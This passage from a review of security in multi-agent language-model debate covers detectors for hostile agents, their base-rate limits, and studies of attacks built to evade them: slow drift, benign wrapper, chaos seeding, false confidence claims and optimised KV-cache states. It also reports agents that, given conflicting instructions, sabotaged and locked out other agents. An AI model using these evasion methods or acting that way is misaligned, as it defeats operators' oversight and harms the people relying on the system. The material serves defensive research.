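Several later papers accept the calculation but question its assumption that agents only count answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that beliefs move towards the right answer on average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents trained to criticise what they have read before updating. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' theory with another in which debate can beat voting if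 some agents start with the right answer. An attacker can weaken the link between confidence and correctness by claiming high confidence, and can get past agents trained to criticise by writing an argument that survives their criticism.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of debate into three parts. Debate can rescue a right answer that only a minority gave, find one that nobody gave, or overturn one that the vote had already chosen. Suppose a vote is right on 70% of questions, a minority has the right answer on 15%, and nobody has it on the other 15%. If debate rescues 40% of the minority answers, finds 5% of the missing ones and overturns 5% of the vote's right answers, accuracy rises by 6 + 0.75 − 3.5 = 3.25 points. If a persuasive attacker raises the share of right answers overturned to 15%, accuracy falls by 3.75 points.

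In tests with Qwen3-4B and no attacker, debate averaged 74.8% accuracy over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 samples. Most of the gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 points.

A group of agents can try to combine the benefits of voting and discussion by storing each agent's first answer and opening a discussion only when the vote is close. An attacker could still trigger discussions by always voting for the strongest wrong answer. The system could therefore keep the result of the first vote unless the discussion produces something the system can check without trusting the speaker, such as a calculation or a program that passes a test.

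## Detecting and removing suspect agents

Credibility weights leave a hostile agent's arguments in the discussion. A system that can identify the hostile agent can also block its messages, but it risks blocking an honest agent by mistake, perhaps the only one with the right answer.

### Lower weight or exclusion

Down-weighting can be gradual or steep. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* uses gradual trust weights, which it prints beside each message, while MiniRep cuts the weight steeply when its risk detector flags an answer. Exclusion sets an agent's weight to zero and usually hides its messages too. In debate tests by Ju and colleagues, the filters removed a rejected agent's argument and answer from what the other agents read.

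Which is better depends on how often the detector is right. Suppose nine honest agents work with one adversary, and a detector catches 80% of adversaries and wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. If its errors are independent, it removes at least one honest agent in 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37% of cases. On average it raises 0.8 correct flags and 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 false ones, so 0.8/1.25 = 64% of its flags are correct.

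That share falls quickly when adversaries are rare. The table applies the log-odds formula to two-option questions, assuming that honest agents are right 80% of the time and adversaries are always wrong. The last column compares the best voting weight for a flagged agent with the weight of an unflagged one.

| Groups of ten that contain an adversary | Flags that are correct | Best relative weight for a flagged agent |
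|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 0% |
| 1 in 10 | 14% | 58% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6% | 94% |

Under these assumptions, excluding a flagged agent from the vote makes sense only if more than 37.5% of flags are correct. Below that, the agent's vote still contains useful information. A persuasive adversary can do more harm through its messages than through its vote, so a system could hide a suspect's messages but still count the answer it gave before the discussion, at a lower weight.

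Attacks may be rarer in practice than in most published tests. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they trained ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 87.9% of the time (its AUROC). If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct. These detectors check logs of single agents using tools, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting attacks in a group of agents.

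### What detectors look at

Many detectors look for messages that differ from the rest. G-Safeguard (2025) turns each message into an embedding, uses a neural network to combine it with information about who talks to whom, and cuts off agents whose messages look abnormal. GUARDIAN (2025) also tracks how the conversation changes from round to round. Sudden changes can expose an agent that has just turned hostile, but an honest agent also changes suddenly when it adopts a better answer.

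Other detectors judge the content of a message, for example whether its argument is sound given the question. This is closer to what the operator wants to know, but such a detector has the same weaknesses as any other judge.

A detector can also examine a model's internal activations. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) averaged agents' final-layer activations from normal runs, then flagged any agent whose activations pointed in a sufficiently different direction from that average. Across five kinds of attack, the method wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of honest agents, compared with 20% to 26% for G-Safeguard. When agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds, G-Safeguard's rate rose to between 45% and 50%, while the activation method's hardly changed. The method needs access to each model's activations, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could shift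 them gradually without being flagged.

All of these detectors depend on examples of normal behaviour, attacks or both. *OpenEvoShield* points out that attackers adapt to defences and that normal behaviour changes, for instance when a system takes on new work, so a detector can become less accurate over time.

### SentinelNet

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, gave agents their own copies of a small detector that scores what the others write. To train it, they simulated debates in which one or two of five agents tried to mislead the rest, using three published attack methods. This produced more than 100,000 training pairs. Each training example contains the question, a summary of the debate so far, a good response, a bad response and a reference answer. The detector, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters, learns a score R that minimises

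−log σ(R_good − R_bad) − α log σ(R_good − R_reference), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The first term is 0.69 when the good and bad responses score the same and 0.13 when the good one scores two points higher, so training pushes the two scores apart. The second term keeps shrinking as the good response's score rises above the reference's, so it rewards the detector for scoring a debater's answer above the reference, although Feng and Pan describe it as aligning good responses with the reference.

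Because training uses only differences between scores, no particular score marks an agent as hostile. SentinelNet therefore relies on rankings. In each round, an agent with a detector does the following:

1. It scores every agent's message, given the question and the debate so far.
2. It adds the k agents with the lowest scores to its own blacklist, which is permanent.
3. It ignores the messages of everyone on the list, summarises the rest and writes its next answer.

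In Feng and Pan's method, an agent's credit score starts afresh each round, so one bad round is enough to put the agent on the list, and later good answers cannot get it off.

The rule also blacklists k agents in the first round whether or not any are hostile. With k = 1 and no adversary, every detector blacklists an honest agent. With k = 1 and three adversaries, two may never be blacklisted, because the published procedure still ranks agents already on the list and the same adversary can come last every time. The rule works best when k equals the number of adversaries, which the operator usually does not know.

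In the tests, five honest agents faced three adversaries. Detection was close to 100% within two rounds according to the paper's abstract, but accuracy in the detailed results was 85.9% to 92.1%, depending on the dataset. The detector wrongly flagged 8% to 13% of honest agents and missed 9% to 14% of adversaries. If these errors were independent, the detector would remove at least one of the five honest agents in 34% to 50% of cases and miss at least one of the three adversaries in 25% to 36%.

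Removing agents still helped the group. By the third round, accuracy rose from 70% to 90% under a persuasion attack and from 74% to 86% under AutoInject, an attack missing from the training data. Accuracy without an attack was 97% to 98%, so the group regained about three quarters of the accuracy lost to the persuasion attack and about half of that lost to AutoInject. The abstract's claim that SentinelNet recovers 95% of system accuracy fits only the weaker attacks, and only if it means 95% of the accuracy without an attack rather than 95% of the lost accuracy.

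Detection made each round take about 5% longer. But if every agent scores every other, the number of scores grows with the square of the group's size.

Feng and Pan argue that an attacker who distorts the debate gradually would still end up at the bottom of the ranking, and that independent scoring limits collusion. They tested neither claim. If the detector cannot solve a question itself, a plausible wrong answer may well outrank a clumsy correct one.

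### Messages that stay close to honest ones

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested gradual distortion against G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*. They argue that these defences did well in earlier tests because the attackers were easy to spot. The attackers argued forcefully for one answer, while the honest agents wrote short, factual notes. A detector trained on such clear differences can separate the two groups without learning the precise boundary between honest and malicious messages.

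An attacker can evade a detector that scores message embeddings by keeping its messages close to honest ones. Suppose the detector accepts any message with a score of at least 0, every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings. Then any message within γ/L of an honest one will pass. If γ is 2 and L is 10, the attacker only has to stay within 0.2 of some honest message.

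Three attacks exploit this. *Slow drift* starts with the right answer and moves towards the wrong one over several rounds. *Benign wrapper* adds a short instruction, such as "choose C", to a long and reasonable explanation. *Chaos seeding* encourages the honest agents to disagree, so their messages vary more and the attacker no longer stands out.

The average distance between a benign-wrapper message and an honest one was 0.156, slightly less than the 0.162 between two honest agents that gave different answers. A distance threshold strict enough to catch this attack would therefore also flag many honest agents that disagree with each other.

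The table shows the group's accuracy on MMLU questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives the accuracy with the defence that Zhang, Zheng and Chen propose.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Obvious | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Slow drift | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Benign wrapper | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
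| Chaos seeding | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

With no defence, the subtle attacks did less damage than the obvious one, so each defence is best judged against the "No defence" column. G-Safeguard added 21 points against the obvious attack but only 7 against slow drift and 4 against chaos seeding, and it lowered the result by 9 points against the benign wrapper. GUARDIAN worsened results under all three subtle attacks, presumably because it cut off honest agents and left the attacker in place.

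G-Safeguard did work in some cases. With Qwen3-4B on grade-school mathematics, the subtle attacks reduced accuracy from 91.2% to 80.6% on average, and G-Safeguard raised it to 89.3%.

The proposed defence measures how uncertain a model was when choosing each token of its message. This uncertainty is the entropy of the token probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a probability of 99%. The defence averages the entropy of the most uncertain tokens in a message. It then either withholds low-confidence messages or labels every message with its confidence and tells the other agents to discount the uncertain ones.

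This helped in every combination of model and task tested, although the gains against the benign wrapper and chaos seeding were only 9 and 7 points in the table above. Without an attack, it reduced performance by at most 2 points. But the three attacks were designed to evade detection by embeddings, and none was designed to make the attacker's model sound certain. An attacker that runs its own model could also report false probabilities, a weakness that also limits confidence probes in peer-to-peer networks.

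Detection also becomes harder as the discussion goes on, because honest agents start repeating what the attacker said. Without filtering, the embedding signal for the subtle attacks fell from 0.60 in the first round to 0.50 in the third, and the confidence signal fell from 0.83 to 0.55. If these figures are AUROCs, like others in the paper, 0.50 is no better than chance. Withholding low-confidence messages from the start kept the confidence signal at 0.75 in the third round. The attack also succeeded less often when agents had fewer links, with a success rate of 48% in a fully connected group and 16% in the sparsest network tested. A detector should therefore act on the first messages, before agents have influenced each other.

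### Correct agents that look abnormal

An honest agent can be an outlier because it knows something the others don't. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three points for A, and each also knows a different point for B. Each agent therefore sees more support for A, although together they know four points for B. The first agent to argue for B disagrees with everyone else and relies on a fact that no other agent can confirm. If a detector removes it before it shares that fact, the remaining agents know only three points for each candidate.

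*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) measured how much such agents matter. The study divided the evidence for each of 65 questions among several specialists, who reported to a coordinator. In one version, each specialist sent a short written statement. In another, it also sent its *KV cache*, the internal record a model builds as it reads, so the coordinator could use more than the specialist wrote. Exact-match accuracy was 23.1% with text alone and 33.8% with the cache added, a difference of seven questions that could be due to chance.

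They then reran the questions with different subsets of specialists. For 10 of the 21 questions that the coordinator answered correctly using internal states, and 7 of the 16 it answered correctly using text, leaving out one particular specialist made the answer wrong. So in this kind of task, removing a single honest agent often makes a correct answer wrong.

A filter that checked the written statements barely distinguished honest specialists from dishonest ones. When one specialist per question was told to support a wrong answer, the filter rejected 33 of the 65 dishonest specialists and 89 of the 188 honest ones. Only 27% of its rejections were correct, compared with the 26% expected from rejecting specialists at random. The filter lowered accuracy under attack from 23.1% to 20.0%.

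Checking the internal states directly worked well against crude attacks. A rule that rejected unusually large states caught every corrupted specialist and no honest ones when the attacker replaced its state with random values or multiplied it by eight. But an attacker with full access to the coordinator's model could keep the state at a normal size and optimise its direction. This cut accuracy from 32.3% to 7.7%, and the rule caught none of the 65 attacks. With a trained detector, accuracy under an attack optimised to evade it was 9.2%, slightly below the 10.8% from dropping specialists at random under a matched limit.

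Brito and Baquero conclude that the system should check whether anyone altered a state in transit instead of looking for states that seem abnormal. Each specialist attaches a code computed from its state and a secret key, and the coordinator rejects any state that doesn't match its code. In a replay of recorded data, this check accepted all 774 genuine states and rejected all 295 altered ones. Unlike an anomaly detector, it does not reject an honest specialist for holding unusual evidence. But it also does not detect a specialist that sends a false state with a valid code.

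An agent can also be honest and wrong. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave some agents a misleading passage to read, which lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Removing an agent that has read such a passage may help with the current question, but recording it as hostile would be a mistake. When most of the group had read the passage, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points over voting. The agents worth keeping are then in the minority, so a detector that removes outliers would tend to remove them.

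### Suspicion silences dissent, and openness invites manipulation

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports separate tests of these two dangers. In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not told that any source might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had said. At higher rates of lying, Claude Sonnet models' accuracy on the route decisions fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

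The second test scattered information as in the hiring example. Groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models 17% to 36%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the shared evidence misled most groups. A single agent given all the facts was right almost every time, so the difficulty lay in bringing the information together, not in using it.

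Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting overall would fix one problem and worsen the other. More sceptical agents would resist the lying scout but also dismiss a colleague with a decisive private fact, while more trusting agents would listen to both. The tests do not vary an agent's level of trust, so they do not measure this trade-off. Mythos 5 did best on both problems, which suggests that a more capable model can avoid part of the trade-off.

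The two tests also suggest that contradicted facts are a better reason to exclude an agent than disagreement with other agents' conclusions. One of Anthropic's comparison strategies for the first test ignores a scout once its reports contradict those of two others, which works because several scouts can see the same part of the world. An agent reporting a fact that only it knows contradicts nobody, so a rule based on contradicted facts would keep it in the discussion, while a rule based on unusual conclusions might exclude it. Two colluding scouts could still get an honest one excluded by contradicting it, and an attacker could invent private facts that nobody can check. A system can ask for evidence of such a fact, such as a document or a test result, before deciding whether to trust the agent.

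An honest agent is even easier to misjudge when the other agents all share a different model, because their similarity to one another could make it look abnormal. Anthropic found that agents running on the same model often behave almost identically. In one experiment, 18 of 30 chose the same name for their branch of a software project.

Agents can also misjudge each other's intentions. When Anthropic gave three agents conflicting instructions for the same software, without telling them about each other, they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Many responded with sabotage, and some locked the others out of the system. None was an adversary in the sense used here, since each was following its instructions. Such mistakes are a reason not to let agents remove one another without an outside check.

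### What to do after a flag

Removing an agent does the most harm when no other agent can fill its role. Xu and colleagues compared two ways of handling the same flagged agents on a task where five agents each did one step, such as finding documents or selecting evidence. The system produced a final answer in 68% of runs when they isolated the flagged agents and in 98% when they corrected the agents' activations instead. Attacks also succeeded less often with correction (5% against 15%). These completion rates include wrong answers, but they also report that correction restored accuracy almost fully.

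The correction moves an agent's activations part or all of the way back towards the normal average. With the reported settings, an agent at a distance of 0.12 from normal gets no correction, one at 0.20 is moved about a third of the way, and one at 0.35 or more is moved the whole way. A false flag just above the threshold therefore changes an honest agent very little. A large correction could still erase whatever made a correct but unusual agent different.

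When every agent in a group answers the same question, an operator can compute the group's answer with and without the suspect agent's vote. If the answer is the same, the vote did not matter, although the suspect may still have influenced the other agents. If the answer changes, the operator can check that question more thoroughly.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Its influence can survive in shared memory, files, permissions it has passed on and agents it has started, according to *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. Recovery means tracing and repairing all of these, then checking that the repair worked. The review found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment. In a debate, the simplest repair is to return to the agents' first answers and restart the discussion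 without the suspect's messages. Storing those answers also lets the operator reinstate an honest agent that was flagged by mistake.
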